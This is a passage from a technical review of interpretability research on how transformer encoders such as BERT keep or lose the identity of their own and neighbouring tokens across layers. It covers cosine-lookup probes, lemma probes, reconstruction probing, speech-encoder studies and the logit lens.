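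A high recovery rate doesn't mean that the hidden state consists mostly of its own token. Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly each hidden state reacts to small changes in each input vector, and turned the results into shares:

$$c_{j \to i}^{(l)} = \frac{\big\lVert \partial h_i^{(l)} / \partial x_j \big\rVert}{\sum_m \big\lVert \partial h_i^{(l)} / \partial x_m \big\rVert}$$

The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share at 30% of positions, but the lookup at layer 12 failed at only 7% of positions. These shares measure sensitivity, which isn't quite the same as content.

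### Using a probe on another layer

Brunner and colleagues also tested probes on layers other than the one they were trained on. The layer 1 probe's accuracy drops quickly with depth, falling below 70% at layers 11 and 12. The layer 12 probe scores 94% on its own layer, and its accuracy rises almost steadily on earlier layers. The layer 6 probe does better on earlier layers and worse on later ones.

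Brunner and colleagues take this to mean that the nature of token identity changes as tokens pass through the model. But the asymmetry could also arise if the token's own component hardly changed. Suppose that each hidden state is roughly

$$h_i^{(l)} \approx A x_i + c_i^{(l)},$$

where $A$ is the same at every layer and $c_i^{(l)}$ is everything that attention and the feed-forward steps have added so far. In late layers $c$ is large, so training teaches the probe to ignore the directions in which it varies. On early layers, the same probe faces an easier version of the problem. A probe trained on layer 1 has seen little of this added material and never learned to ignore it. The assumption of a constant $A$ is surely too simple, but it is plausible as an approximation because each step in a transformer adds its output to the existing vector.

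The last layer is a special case, because even the probe for layer 11 does markedly worse on layer 12. Brunner and colleagues suspect that the cause is BERT's second training task, in which the model judges whether one passage follows another using only the final hidden state of the marker at the start of the text. To check, they looked at versions of BERT trained further on two classification tasks that also use only this marker. Matching last-layer vectors to those one layer earlier became much harder by Euclidean distance but hardly any harder by cosine distance. This kind of training therefore seems to affect the lengths of the last layer's vectors more than their directions.

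### From 58 candidates to a whole vocabulary

The 93% success rate would probably be lower if the lookup had to search BERT's entire vocabulary. Each failure means that at least one wrong candidate was nearer than the right one, so on average at least 0.07 of the 57 wrong candidates were nearer per lookup. If tokens in the rest of the vocabulary were nearer at the same rate, about 37 of the 30,522 tokens would be nearer on average.

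This average doesn't determine the accuracy. If the 37 rivals were spread evenly over all positions, a search of the whole vocabulary would almost never succeed. If they were concentrated at the 7% of positions where the lookup already fails, accuracy would stay near 93%. The actual accuracy is probably between these extremes. A search of the whole vocabulary also has to separate close rivals such as "dog" and "dogs", which a search among 58 candidates rarely has to do because they seldom occur in the same short text.

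Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, did search whole vocabularies. They studied Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, which are left-to-right models, and two embedding models, whose developers trained them to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Each of these models has a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens. For every layer they tested, they trained a linear map and scored each token $v$ by the cosine between the mapped hidden state and the token's input embedding $e_v$:

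$$s_v = \cos\big(Wh + b,\; e_v\big)$$

The training text came from Wikipedia, in sequences of 50 tokens.

Like the probe of Chinchinian and colleagues, this one learns only a small square matrix and uses the model's token vectors. It can therefore predict a token that never occurred in the probe's training text, so a lack of examples is less likely to explain poor accuracy.

### A dip in the middle layers

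BERT-base loses token information gradually in the experiment with 58 candidates. Rizwan and colleagues instead found that probe accuracy is very high in the earliest layers and lowest about 40–60% of the way through the network. Accuracy then partly recovers before dropping again near the output.

The final drop is easy to explain in left-to-right models because the last hidden states have to predict the next token, and the current token is useful only as a clue. The dip in the middle is harder to explain. Rizwan and colleagues found little sign that the middle layers replace the exact word with its meaning. Performance on many tests of meaning, including text classification and retrieval, also stagnated or fell over roughly the same layers. So did the accuracy of linear probes that distinguish word senses in Gemma 3, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money.

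Hidden states in the middle layers still depend on wording. Rizwan and colleagues compared sentences such as "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" with a paraphrase and with a near copy that changes the meaning, here by replacing "open" with "closed". A sentence passes the test if it and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the near copy. When they averaged the hidden states over each sentence, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers. Shared words can thus make two sentences' hidden states similar even at a depth where a linear probe has trouble recovering the individual words.

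One of the embedding models, KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, is an encoder, a version of Gemma 3 in which every position can attend to every other. It shows a similar dip, so restricted attention can't be the whole explanation. But it began as a left-to-right model, and the dip may have carried over with the weights.

### Lemmas in 25 models

A proper comparison of encoders and left-to-right models requires using the same probe on both. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) does this for 25 models, but its probes predict a word's lemma, or dictionary form, rather than the exact token. For example, "walk", "walks" and "walked" all have the label "walk". If the model splits a word into several tokens, the probe reads the last one, which is also where Feucht and colleagues observed token erasure in Llama-2-7b.

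These are the accuracies of their linear probes on English text at five depths, from the bottom of the network (0%) to the top (100%):

| Model | Type | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| BERT-large | encoder | 89.6% | 82.0% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 53.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | encoder | 91.4% | 80.5% | 67.3% | 48.2% | 30.9% |
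| GPT-2 Small | left-to-right | 84.0% | 73.7% | 67.1% | 61.8% | 53.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | left-to-right | 98.0% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 77.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | left-to-right | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | left-to-right | 83.2% | 88.3% | 75.5% | 80.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | left-to-right | 91.6% | 95.2% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 78.1% |

Accuracy falls steadily in all three encoders. Li and Subramani found that it declines more steeply, on average, in encoders than in left-to-right models, but size accounts for some of this difference. GPT-2 Small has as many layers as BERT-base and vectors of the same length, and the two models' accuracies never differ by more than about five points.

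In Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, token recovery is at or near its lowest halfway through the layers, then partly rises again. This resembles the dip that Rizwan and colleagues found with a different target and probe, so the dip is probably not an artefact of either design. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B, which are also left-to-right models, show a steady decline instead.

The dip also doesn't simply follow from how compressed the hidden states are. In Pythia's middle layers, a handful of directions account for almost all the variation between vectors, yet the lemma probe scores 86.5% there, so directions with little variation can evidently still identify words. Gemma-2-2B has no such bottleneck, but its probe scores 69.4%.

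Grammatical form persists through the layers much better than the lemma does. Probes for features such as tense and number scored 93.4% at the bottom of BERT-base and 95.1% at the top. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because there are only a few grammatical forms and many lemmas. Rare lemmas account for most of the errors.

Some of the decline appears to result from training. Li and Subramani probed OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B at several training checkpoints and found that lemma accuracy was higher at early checkpoints than at late ones. They also probed attention outputs separately from the full hidden states. In the middle layers, accuracy was roughly 20–40% on attention outputs and 60–90% on hidden states. A word's identity therefore seems to survive mainly because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

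### Linear and nonlinear lemma probes

Li and Subramani conclude that lemmas are encoded increasingly nonlinearly in deeper layers. Their nonlinear probe, which has one hidden layer of 64 units, is slightly more accurate than the linear one at most depths. An earlier version of their paper gives accuracies for nouns, averaged over all layers. The nonlinear probe did better than the linear one on BERT-base (77.5% versus 63.6%) but worse on Pythia-6.9B (77.4% versus 85.6%).

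These gaps are weak evidence about how the models encode words, because the probes differ in more than linearity. The linear probe minimises squared error on labels with a single 1 among thousands of zeros, while the nonlinear one minimises cross-entropy, which is better suited to choosing among many classes. The nonlinear probe also compresses its input to 64 numbers, a severe limit for a model with much longer vectors, such as Pythia-6.9B. Brunner and colleagues trained both their probes on BERT-base with the same loss and found almost no difference under cosine distance. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy would show how much of the 14-point gap for BERT-base is due to the loss.

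Li and Subramani also report selectivity, using a control task that gives each word form a random label. For lemmas, selectivity is mostly between 5 and 18 points. They infer that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. But the control has nearly the same flaw for lemmas as for token identity. If a lemma occurs in only one form, its real and random labels are equally arbitrary names for the same word. The two tasks differ only where several forms share a lemma, as "walk" and "walked" do. Selectivity would therefore be low even if every hidden state identified its word perfectly.

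### How much the task explains

The 93% and the 50.7% both come from the last layer of BERT-base, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. The lemma probe scores only 85.8% even at the bottom of the network, where the vector has hardly changed, so about 14 points are missing before the later layers. Some words are too rare for the probe to learn, and others lose their stem when the probe reads only their last token.

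Accuracy falls by another 35 points between the bottom and top layers, which could still be compatible with the 93%. As the hidden state takes in more context, a word may remain distinguishable from 57 others in the same text but no longer from every similar word in the language. The lookup is also given the input vectors of all candidates and can use position, whereas the lemma probe has to learn each label from examples and gets no help from position.

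Other differences come from the models. With the same text and the same kind of probe, accuracy at the last layer is 53.1% for BERT-large and 30.9% for DeBERTa-v3-large, which has the same number of layers. This fits the argument in *ModernELECTRA* that DeBERTa-v3's training task lets the last layer discard the token's identity. It doesn't prove that argument, since the two models also differ in training data and in how they handle position.

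### Adding a second training objective

A cleaner test of the training task would keep everything else the same. Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, comes close by training two small encoders of the same design on Wikipedia text. One learned only by masked language modelling. The other, the hybrid, also had to predict hidden states. It saw a text with blocks of tokens missing and had to estimate the vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computed for those blocks from the full text. The two losses were combined as

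$$L = \lambda L_{\text{predict}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{mask}},$$

with $\lambda$ learned during training. The idea is that restoring the exact word forces an encoder to keep track of word identity, while predicting a vector may reward it for capturing the meaning.

Boukhari then trained linear probes on a single vector per sentence, which combined the hidden states of all its tokens. The "token probe" had to name the most frequent token in the sentence. This isn't a probe at offset 0, but it does test how much information about individual words the hidden states carry. With a weighted combination called attention pooling, these were the results on five standard datasets:

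| Dataset | Masking only | Hybrid | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75.4% | 66.3% | 9.1 |
| MRPC | 67.8% | 61.6% | 6.2 |
| MNLI | 74.0% | 68.5% | 5.5 |
| CoLA | 87.0% | 81.3% | 5.7 |
| STS-B | 65.4% | 59.2% | 6.2 |

As expected, the hybrid is less accurate on every dataset, but the difference depends heavily on how the hidden states are combined. Boukhari's other results imply that with a plain average it shrinks to between 1 and 4 points on SST-2, MRPC, MNLI and STS-B. The most frequent token in an English sentence is often "the" or a punctuation mark, and Boukhari reports no baseline that always guesses the most common answer.

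The hybrid may also have lost token information because masked language modelling had less weight in its training. The encoder learns $\lambda$ by minimising the total loss, which shifts weight toward the smaller of the two losses. The prediction loss cannot exceed 2, while the masking loss starts at around 10 for a vocabulary of this size, so the weight moves away from masking at least early in training. A second baseline, with the masking loss scaled down by the same amount and no prediction task, would separate the two explanations. Both encoders are also weak because they trained for only three passes over the text. On SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, linear classifiers on their sentence vectors score 67.6% for the hybrid and 68.7% for masking alone.

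## Recovering tokens at other positions in an encoder

BERT's hidden states hold information about neighbouring tokens, but much less than about the token at their own position. When a probe correctly predicts a neighbour, the hidden state may contain a copy of that token's identity, or the neighbour may be predictable from the other words. Some probes recover only a feature of the neighbour, for example that it is singular.

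### Finding the neighbour in the same text

Brunner and colleagues repeated their lookup on BERT-base for the three tokens on each side of position $i$, changing only the target from $x_i$ to $x_{i+k}$. They tried linear and nonlinear maps, each with cosine and Euclidean distance.

The lookup recovers neighbouring tokens far less often than the token at the probed position. Its success rate falls with distance from that position and with layer depth. Results differ for left and right neighbours, and Brunner and colleagues conclude that BERT treats the two sides differently even though its training uses both.

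Some of this success may come from position. Each input vector contains a position vector, which is the same for a given position in every text. If a hidden state encoded only that it was at position 12, a map for offset −1 could learn to output the vector for position 11, and the lookup might then pick the right candidate without any information about the token. The low success rates suggest that this shortcut rarely works. But it would help most in the early layers, because BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. The success rate could therefore fall with depth even if the information about neighbouring tokens stayed constant.

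Word pairs are another possible source of correct answers, and they could also explain the difference between left and right. In a long text, the pair of previous and current token has the same distribution as the pair of current and next token, so

$$\mathrm{H}(x_{i-1} \mid x_i) = \mathrm{H}(x_{i-1}, x_i) - \mathrm{H}(x_i) = \mathrm{H}(x_{i+1} \mid x_i).$$

Measured in bits, the current token is equally informative about the previous and next tokens, but the share of correct top guesses can still differ. The word before "Francisco" is almost always "San", while "San" can also be followed by "Diego" or "Jose". Such differences may not balance out over a whole text. Comparing cross-entropy would be fairer, because an ideal word-pair baseline would score the same in both directions.

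### Why a token stays recognisable in a mixed vector

Brunner and colleagues' Hidden Token Attribution measures how sensitive hidden states are to each input vector. By this measure, the median share of a position's own token falls to 10.7% after the last layer, yet the lookup still identifies 93% of these tokens. A rough calculation shows how both results are possible.

Treat the shares as the lengths of the components that the input tokens contribute to a hidden state. In a text of 58 tokens, the other 57 have 89.3% between them, or about 1.6% each. If their components point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, and their sum has a length of only

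$$\sqrt{57} \times 1.57 \approx 11.8.$$

The position's own token, at 10.7, is therefore almost as strong as all the others combined, at 11.8. Because the vector has 768 dimensions, the sum of the others contributes only about $11.8/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.4$ along any single direction. A probe aligned with the token's own direction can easily detect a component of 10.7. In a real model the shares are uneven and the directions are related, but a small share can still be enough for a probe to recover the token.

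This doesn't explain why the lookup can succeed at positions where another token has a larger share. There are no such positions in the first three layers, but they make up 18% of positions after layer 6, and in the deeper layers they always outnumber the failed lookups. The lookup can probably still succeed because the tokens arrive by different routes. A position's own token mostly stays in the vector because each layer adds to what is already there. Other tokens arrive through attention, which transforms them. A map trained on the position's own token can learn to ignore these transformed components, even when one is large.

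The percentages also depend heavily on the measure. *On the Validity of Self-Attention as Explanation in Transformer Models*, an earlier version of the paper, used a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases and weighted each number in the hidden state by its effect on the model's output. In that version, the median share was 42.6% after the first layer and 7.5% after layer 11.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, get a very different picture by looking at one layer at a time. They split the output of the attention step, including the addition and rescaling, into a part $o_i$ from the position's own vector and a part $c_i$ from all other positions. The context's share is

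$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert o_i \rVert}.$$

In BERT-base this share averages 18.8%, whereas attention weights alone would suggest 97.1%. The share is low partly because the vector that attention contributes is much shorter than the one it is added to. It is also low because Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of the summed context, in which opposing components cancel. Hidden Token Attribution measures the strength of each token's effect separately before adding them up, so nothing cancels.

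Small amounts of mixing add up over twelve layers. If every layer kept 81.2% of the previous vector and changed nothing else, 8% of the original would remain at the end. This is close to 10.7% partly by luck, since the two measures differ widely for the first layer. The calculation also leaves out the feed-forward steps.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out that removing an input vector to measure these effects also changes the queries and keys, and therefore where attention goes. It instead proposes Value Zeroing, which sets only one token's value vector to zero in a layer and measures how much the outputs at other positions change. This method still measures influence, and a token can influence a vector without being recoverable from it.

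### Which neighbours contribute most

Hidden Token Attribution shows that context in BERT is mostly local. The closest neighbours contribute most at every depth, and their influence is strongest in the first layers. Tokens more than ten positions away have their largest effect in the deeper layers.

Individual words can depart from this pattern. In the sentence about the pie business, the hidden state at "long" depends mainly on "term" and little on the dash between them, and the hidden state at "he" depends most on "said". The hidden state at "fit" depends on the surrounding words in the early layers, and later on its object, "strategy", and on the "fit" in the second sentence. The score at a fixed offset averages over all such relations, so a low score at offset 1 can hide cases where the next word strongly affects the hidden state.

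In the later layers, the vectors at nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep a larger share of their own input than those at determiners and prepositions. The vector at "the" may therefore hold more information about its neighbours than the vector at "dog". Researchers could test this by measuring the accuracy of neighbour probes separately for each type of word.

### A near-perfect probe for the previous token

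The Stanford project by Chinchinian and colleagues avoids the shortcut through position because its probes must predict a token from BERT's whole vocabulary. The students planned 21 linear probes per layer, one for each offset from −10 to 10, trained them on 10,408 Wikipedia articles, and tested them on about 3,500 others.

Besides the small probe that uses BERT's frozen matrix for scoring tokens, the students trained two full matrices, one initialized randomly and the other from BERT's scoring matrix. They tested these two on only a few combinations of layer and offset because they ran out of computing credits.

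Their near-perfect accuracy at offset −1 appears at layers 0, 5 and 11 alike. The suspected cause, a shift of one position between vectors and labels, is only an inference, but it also makes sense of the rest of their results:

| Reported offset | Actual offset if shifted | Reported result | Explanation under a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | near-perfect even at layer 0 | the target is the probed token itself |
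| 0 | 1 | improves from layer 0 to layer 5 | attention brings in the next token |
| −4 and 4 | −3 and 5 | earlier tokens are easier | the earlier token is two positions closer |

A common mistake would produce this shift. BERT adds a marker before the text, so "my" is the first word but has the second vector. If the vectors include the marker and the list of labels doesn't, the vector at "my" is paired with the label "dog", and the label one place earlier is "my".

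The students first suspected BERT's scoring matrix, but the other two versions of the probe gave similar results. The matrix is therefore an unlikely cause, but a shift in the data is still possible. The students also directly compared hidden states at different distances and found that the vectors one position to the left and right were about equally similar to the central one. They noted that this conflicted with the large difference between their probes at offsets −1 and 1. A shift in the token labels would not affect the direct comparison, because it doesn't use them.

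If the data are shifted, a fair comparison of left and right would use the reported offsets −3 and 1, because their targets would be two positions away on either side.

The trends over layers still hold. Reported accuracy at offset 0 rises between layers 0 and 5. If offset 0 is really the next token, the hidden state provides information beyond what word pairs alone provide. Distant tokens become easier to recover in deeper layers, while close ones are harder to recover in late layers than in middle ones. This broadly fits Hidden Token Attribution, in which close neighbours matter most in early layers and distant ones in late layers. Brunner and colleagues found that recovery of close neighbours falls with depth, without a rise towards the middle layers, but fading positional information could explain this.

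If there is a shift, the near-perfect score would also be a useful result about the token at the probed position. It would mean that linear probes can pick that token out of the whole vocabulary even at layer 11, where searches among 58 candidates leave the question open. Retraining the layer 0 probe with the marker accounted for would show whether there is a shift, and would take little compute.

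### Number, animacy and gender of other words

Neighbouring words in natural text predict one another, so it is hard to rule out that a probe is guessing. *Spying on your neighbors* (Klafka and Ettinger, 2020) instead uses generated sentences, all with the same five-word structure as "The lawyer questioned the judge". A probe takes the vector at one word and predicts a property of another, such as whether the subject is singular or plural.

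They built the sentences so that no other word reveals the answer. When the probe tests for the subject's number, the verb is always in the past tense, because a present-tense verb such as "questions" would reveal that the subject is singular. As a check, they trained probes on GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. These probes performed at chance except at the target word itself. Probes on GPT, a left-to-right model, performed at chance at every position before the target.

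Each task had 100 target words, 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences. The probes were nonlinear, with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and used BERT's final layer. The results therefore show what a fairly powerful classifier can extract from that layer, not what a linear probe could extract from it or from the middle layers.

The probes recovered a noun's number almost perfectly from the hidden states of other words, and whether it was animate nearly as well. They recovered information about the subject somewhat less accurately from the object noun. Gender was much harder to recover from other words, with an accuracy of only about 75%, where guessing gives 50%. It was almost perfectly recoverable from the subject itself, as in "waiter" or "waitress". Tense was the hardest verb property to recover in BERT.

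The probes could in principle predict a noun's number by recognizing the noun itself. With 100 target words and 4,000 training sentences, each target appears about 40 times on average, so a probe could learn separately that "lawyer" is singular and "judges" is plural. Klafka and Ettinger don't mention keeping the test nouns out of the training sentences. But a probe that worked this way should do about as well on gender, which is also a fixed property of each noun. The gap between the number and gender results suggests that BERT passes number to other positions separately from the exact word.

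BERT's results stayed much the same when Klafka and Ettinger lengthened the sentences, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", so distance doesn't explain the pattern either.

Information about the whole sentence can spread just as widely. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), linear probes predict which of four sentence patterns a single token comes from. Accuracy is near chance at layer 1 but above 90% from layer 2 through layer 12, even at determiners. A determiner in these later layers therefore carries information that the word alone could not provide. The layer 1 result is surprising for verbs, because a verb such as "give" is a strong clue to the pattern. A probe on it should beat chance unless the sentences balance verbs across the patterns.

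### The identity of other words

Klafka and Ettinger also tested whether a probe could identify exact words, such as which of 30 nouns was the subject. At other positions in the sentence, the probe's accuracy on BERT was far above chance (3.3%) but well below 100%. It stayed fairly even across the sentence, while accuracy on ELMo dropped sharply after the verb. Probes for the verb and the object gave similar results.

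This is better evidence of copying than success on natural text would be. Single words in these sentences don't predict their neighbours, so attention must have moved something specific about "lawyer" into the vector at "questioned". A combination of words could still predict a neighbour slightly, because Klafka and Ettinger chose plausible sentences for most of their tasks.

They conclude that BERT encodes features of surrounding words more strongly than their identity. That is true of accuracy, but not necessarily of the amount of information. A perfect probe for number recovers 1 bit. If all 30 nouns are equally common, a probe that names the right one half the time recovers at least

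$$\log_2 30 - \big(1 + 0.5\,\log_2 29\big) \approx 1.5 \text{ bits},$$

even when its errors are spread evenly over the other 29. The 50% is an invented figure, but it shows that a mediocre score on identity can represent more information than a perfect score on number. By the same calculation, 75% accuracy on gender guarantees only about 0.2 bits.

The gender results suggest that the noun's identity is only partly recoverable from other positions. A probe that could reliably identify the noun could also learn its gender. If gender is recoverable only 75% of the time, the exact noun is probably not much easier to recover, at least for nouns like "waiter" and "waitress".

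BERT may not need to store complete copies of neighbouring words. If "hairy" is masked in "my dog is hairy", its position can attend directly to "dog", so the vector at "is" doesn't need to pass on the whole word. But BERT is also trained on inputs where some tokens might be wrong, and the grammatical number of "dog" helps determine whether "is" or "are" fits at that position.

A single vector can hold the exact tokens from several positions when there are few tokens to distinguish. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies linear probes to recurrent networks that process sequences of six numbers, such as 2, 1, 7, 5, 10, 5. A separate probe for each position recovers the number there from the final hidden state, almost perfectly in the simplest networks but less accurately at some positions in two more complex types. The same paper also recovers the subject,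 verb and object of simple sentences with high accuracy from a large language model's last-layer vector at the full stop.

### Reconstructing words with the encoder's own predictions

A trained probe can always add knowledge of its own. Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction Probing*, avoid this by using the encoder's existing ability to restore masked tokens. Take "Buddy chased Cookie", and suppose that the question is how much the hidden states at "Buddy" help to restore "chased":

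1. Run the full sentence through the model and store the hidden state at "Buddy" after every layer.
2. Mask every other token and run the model again, replacing the vector at "Buddy" with the stored one at each layer.
3. Record the probability $p$ that the model gives to "chased" in its original place.
4. Compare it with the probability $q$ when every token is masked and the model receives no position vectors.

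The comparison uses the log odds ratio:

$$\mathrm{LOR}(p, q) = \ln \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

For example, if the probability rises from 1% to 30%, the result is about 3.7. Kim and colleagues computed this value for every pair of tokens in 10,000 sentences, using BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

Nearby tokens gain most, and the gain drops most sharply between one and two positions away. Pieces of the same word help each other a lot, as do words in a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. More distant grammatical relations help less. These trends overlap, since grammatically related words are often close together.

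In BERT, function words revealed more about the content words they belong to than the reverse. Kim and colleagues had predicted this because a function word carries little information of its own, which leaves more room in its vector for information about other words. The result also fits the finding that determiners and prepositions keep a smaller share of their own input. But RoBERTa showed no consistent difference, and DistilBERT mostly showed the opposite.

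The original token was among BERT's ten most likely predictions only 22.1% of the time, and about 8% of the time for the other two models. Kim and colleagues take these low rates as a sign that the vectors encode something more abstract than the token's identity. A fixed list of the ten most frequent words might do about as well as BERT, because those words make up roughly a quarter of ordinary English text.

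### How much the layers add

Little of the improvement in BERT comes from what its layers add to the vector. Kim and colleagues separated the contributions by adding one component at a time. The total gain is roughly 7 to 10 on the log odds scale, depending on distance. Revealing the input vector of "Buddy" in a masked sentence that already has position vectors accounts for at most about 2.5 of this. Replacing that input vector with the stored hidden states adds no more than about 0.1. The remainder must come mostly from giving the masked sentence its position vectors, which the baseline lacks. BERT is never trained on input without position vectors, so its baseline predictions may be unusually poor.

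The last step matters most for neighbour probes. The stored hidden states come from a run in which "chased" was visible, while the input vector of "Buddy" contains no information from the rest of the sentence. If attention had copied "chased" into the vector at "Buddy" in a form that BERT could use to restore "chased", the probability should have risen. In RoBERTa and DistilBERT, it generally fell or stayed the same.

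Among the 100 pairs for which the stored states helped BERT most, 52 involved restoring an apostrophe from a fragment such as "m" or "re". Without context the fragment is ambiguous, but the stored state shows that it belongs to a contraction such as "I'm". The stored states often hurt when the two tokens form a common pair, such as "United States", because the input vector of "United" is already enough to guess "States" and the added context dilutes that information.

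Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that the layers add nothing useful. Their method puts a vector from a normal sentence into a sentence where every other token is masked, which is unlike anything in the models' training. They suggest masking only the token to be restored. BERT can also normally attend to a neighbouring token directly, so it doesn't have to learn to decode that token from another position's vector. A trained probe might therefore read a copy that BERT doesn't use.

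### Copied and inferred neighbours

The results of Klafka and Ettinger and those of Kim and colleagues are therefore compatible. A trained nonlinear probe recovers words that attention must have brought in when the sentences are controlled, but on natural sentences BERT restores neighbouring words mainly from learned associations between words and gains little from the information its layers have added.

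Replacing the neighbour with an unlikely word would distinguish copied tokens from inferred ones, but neither Brunner and colleagues nor the Stanford students tried this. Their scores on natural text therefore include both in unknown proportions.

A probe for a feature of a neighbouring word, such as its number, needs the layer-0 baseline just as much as a probe for the word's identity. In "the dogs are hairy", a probe on "are" could predict that the previous word is plural without any information from "dogs", because "are" already implies it. Klafka and Ettinger removed this clue by using only past-tense verbs, but such agreement is common in natural text.

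### Neighbouring sounds in speech encoders

The closest recent counterpart to these experiments uses speech. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, three encoders that learn by filling in masked stretches of audio. Each hidden state represents a short slice of sound, called a frame. The researchers asked what the hidden state for a frame in the middle of one speech sound reveals about the sounds before and after it.

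Choi and colleagues used vector arithmetic instead of trained classifiers. *B* and *p* differ in voicing (vibration of the vocal cords), as do *d* and *t*. If voicing corresponds to a consistent direction, the vector for *b* minus the vector for *d* plus the vector for *t* should resemble the vector for *p*. To test whether the vectors also encode neighbouring sounds, they grouped frames by the previous or next sound instead of the current one and repeated the calculation.

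It worked for the immediate neighbours on both sides, especially in later layers, but hardly ever for sounds two places away. Averages over many frames still showed a weaker trace of those sounds. The vectors for features such as voicing were longest for the current sound, shorter for its neighbours, and shortest for sounds two places away.

In speech, unlike text, neighbouring sounds overlap physically, so a frame in the middle of a vowel may already contain acoustic traces of the next consonant. Choi and colleagues therefore ran the same tests on spectral measurements of the audio, which play a role similar to layer 0 in a text encoder. These measurements revealed almost nothing about neighbouring sounds, so the information in the encoders' hidden states probably comes from the layers that mix in context. However, voicing is only a feature, like number and gender, so recovering it doesn't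 identify the neighbouring sound.

Recent work on text with previous-token probes has mostly studied left-to-right models, as in *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026). No one seems to have published a full grid of probe results across layers and offsets for a newer text encoder such as ModernBERT. Even for BERT, no published grid combines correctly aligned labels, a word-pair baseline and a test with replaced neighbours.

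## How an encoder builds its prediction for a masked token

When BERT processes a text with a masked word, the vector at the masked position starts as the sum of the mask token's embedding, a position vector and a passage vector. None of these holds information about the missing word, so a probe at layer 0 can only predict it from word frequencies. Attention then brings in information from other positions. If a probe recovers the word from a later layer, the model has inferred it from context, unless the word also occurs elsewhere in the text.

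Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, followed such inferences through BERT-base. One of their sentences comes from an online review: "they fixed my garage doors in literally less than an hour". With "garage" masked, these are the five most likely words at three depths:

| Layer | Most likely words |
|---|---|
| 3 | own, new, prison, personal, old |
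| 6 | own, private, bedroom, parking, damn |
| 12 | car, garage, front, apartment, bedroom |

At layer 3, most of the candidates are general adjectives that could follow "my". By layer 12, most are things or places that have doors, and "garage" comes second.

### Reading the guess with the model's own output layer

Aoyama and Schneider didn't train a probe to get these words. They passed the hidden states of each layer straight to BERT's output layer, which normally sees only the last one. A blogger called nostalgebraist introduced this technique for GPT-2, a left-to-right model, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), and named it the logit lens, after the scores (logits) that a model computes before the softmax. For GPT-2 the formula is

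$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{(l)}) = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h^{(l)}),$$

where $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, with one row per vocabulary entry. BERT's output layer also has a hidden layer of its own, so in BERT the readout isn't strictly linear.

The lens depends on directions keeping their meaning from layer to layer. If a model rotated its vectors at every layer, it would lose no information, but the output layer would produce nonsense from all layers but the last. This is unlikely because each step in a transformer adds its output to the existing vector, which tends to preserve the meaning of directions. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

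A probe at offset −1 is trained to predict the previous token, however the hidden state encodes it, while the logit lens shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The lens can miss information that matters for later layers but doesn't yet favour any particular word, and later layers may change which word ranks first, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out.

Aoyama and Schneider masked each of the 55,590 tokens in a collection of web reviews, one at a time, and recorded the top guess at every layer. They checked whether it was the original word and whether it at least had the same part of speech. To summarise where the improvement happens, they computed an average layer, weighted by the gain in accuracy $\Delta_l$ from layer $l-1$ to layer $l$:

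$$\bar{l} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{12} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{12} \Delta_l}$$

If all twelve layers contributed equally, the result would be 6.5.

| Masked word | Right part of speech | Right word |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3.68 | 5.22 |
| Determiners | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Verbs | 3.96 | 6.73 |
| Pronouns | 3.91 | 6.76 |
| Nouns | 3.98 | 7.53 |
| Proper nouns | 6.68 | 8.05 |

The encoder's prediction of the part of speech settles early, while its prediction of the exact word keeps improving through most of the network. Guesses with the right part of speech but the wrong word are most common around layers 5 and 6.

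Predictions for words with few alternatives, such as determiners, settle at earlier layers than predictions for nouns. Pronouns are an exception, since their predictions settle late even though English has only a few of them. In one review, a customer writes that Stephanie's knowledge of the market "made us feel secure in our decision to buy when we did". With "us" masked, BERT doesn't rank it first until layer 11, although "our" and "we" are close by. At layer 3, its top guesses are "to", "a" and "him".

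These averages don't prove that BERT works out grammar before meaning. If the missing word is a noun, any noun passes the part-of-speech test, so a guess that improved steadily in every respect would still pass this easier test first.

### Correcting for differences between layers

Aoyama and Schneider acknowledge that training optimises only the last layer for this output. A poor guess at layer 3 may mean that the information is missing, or that the output layer can't read it in that form.

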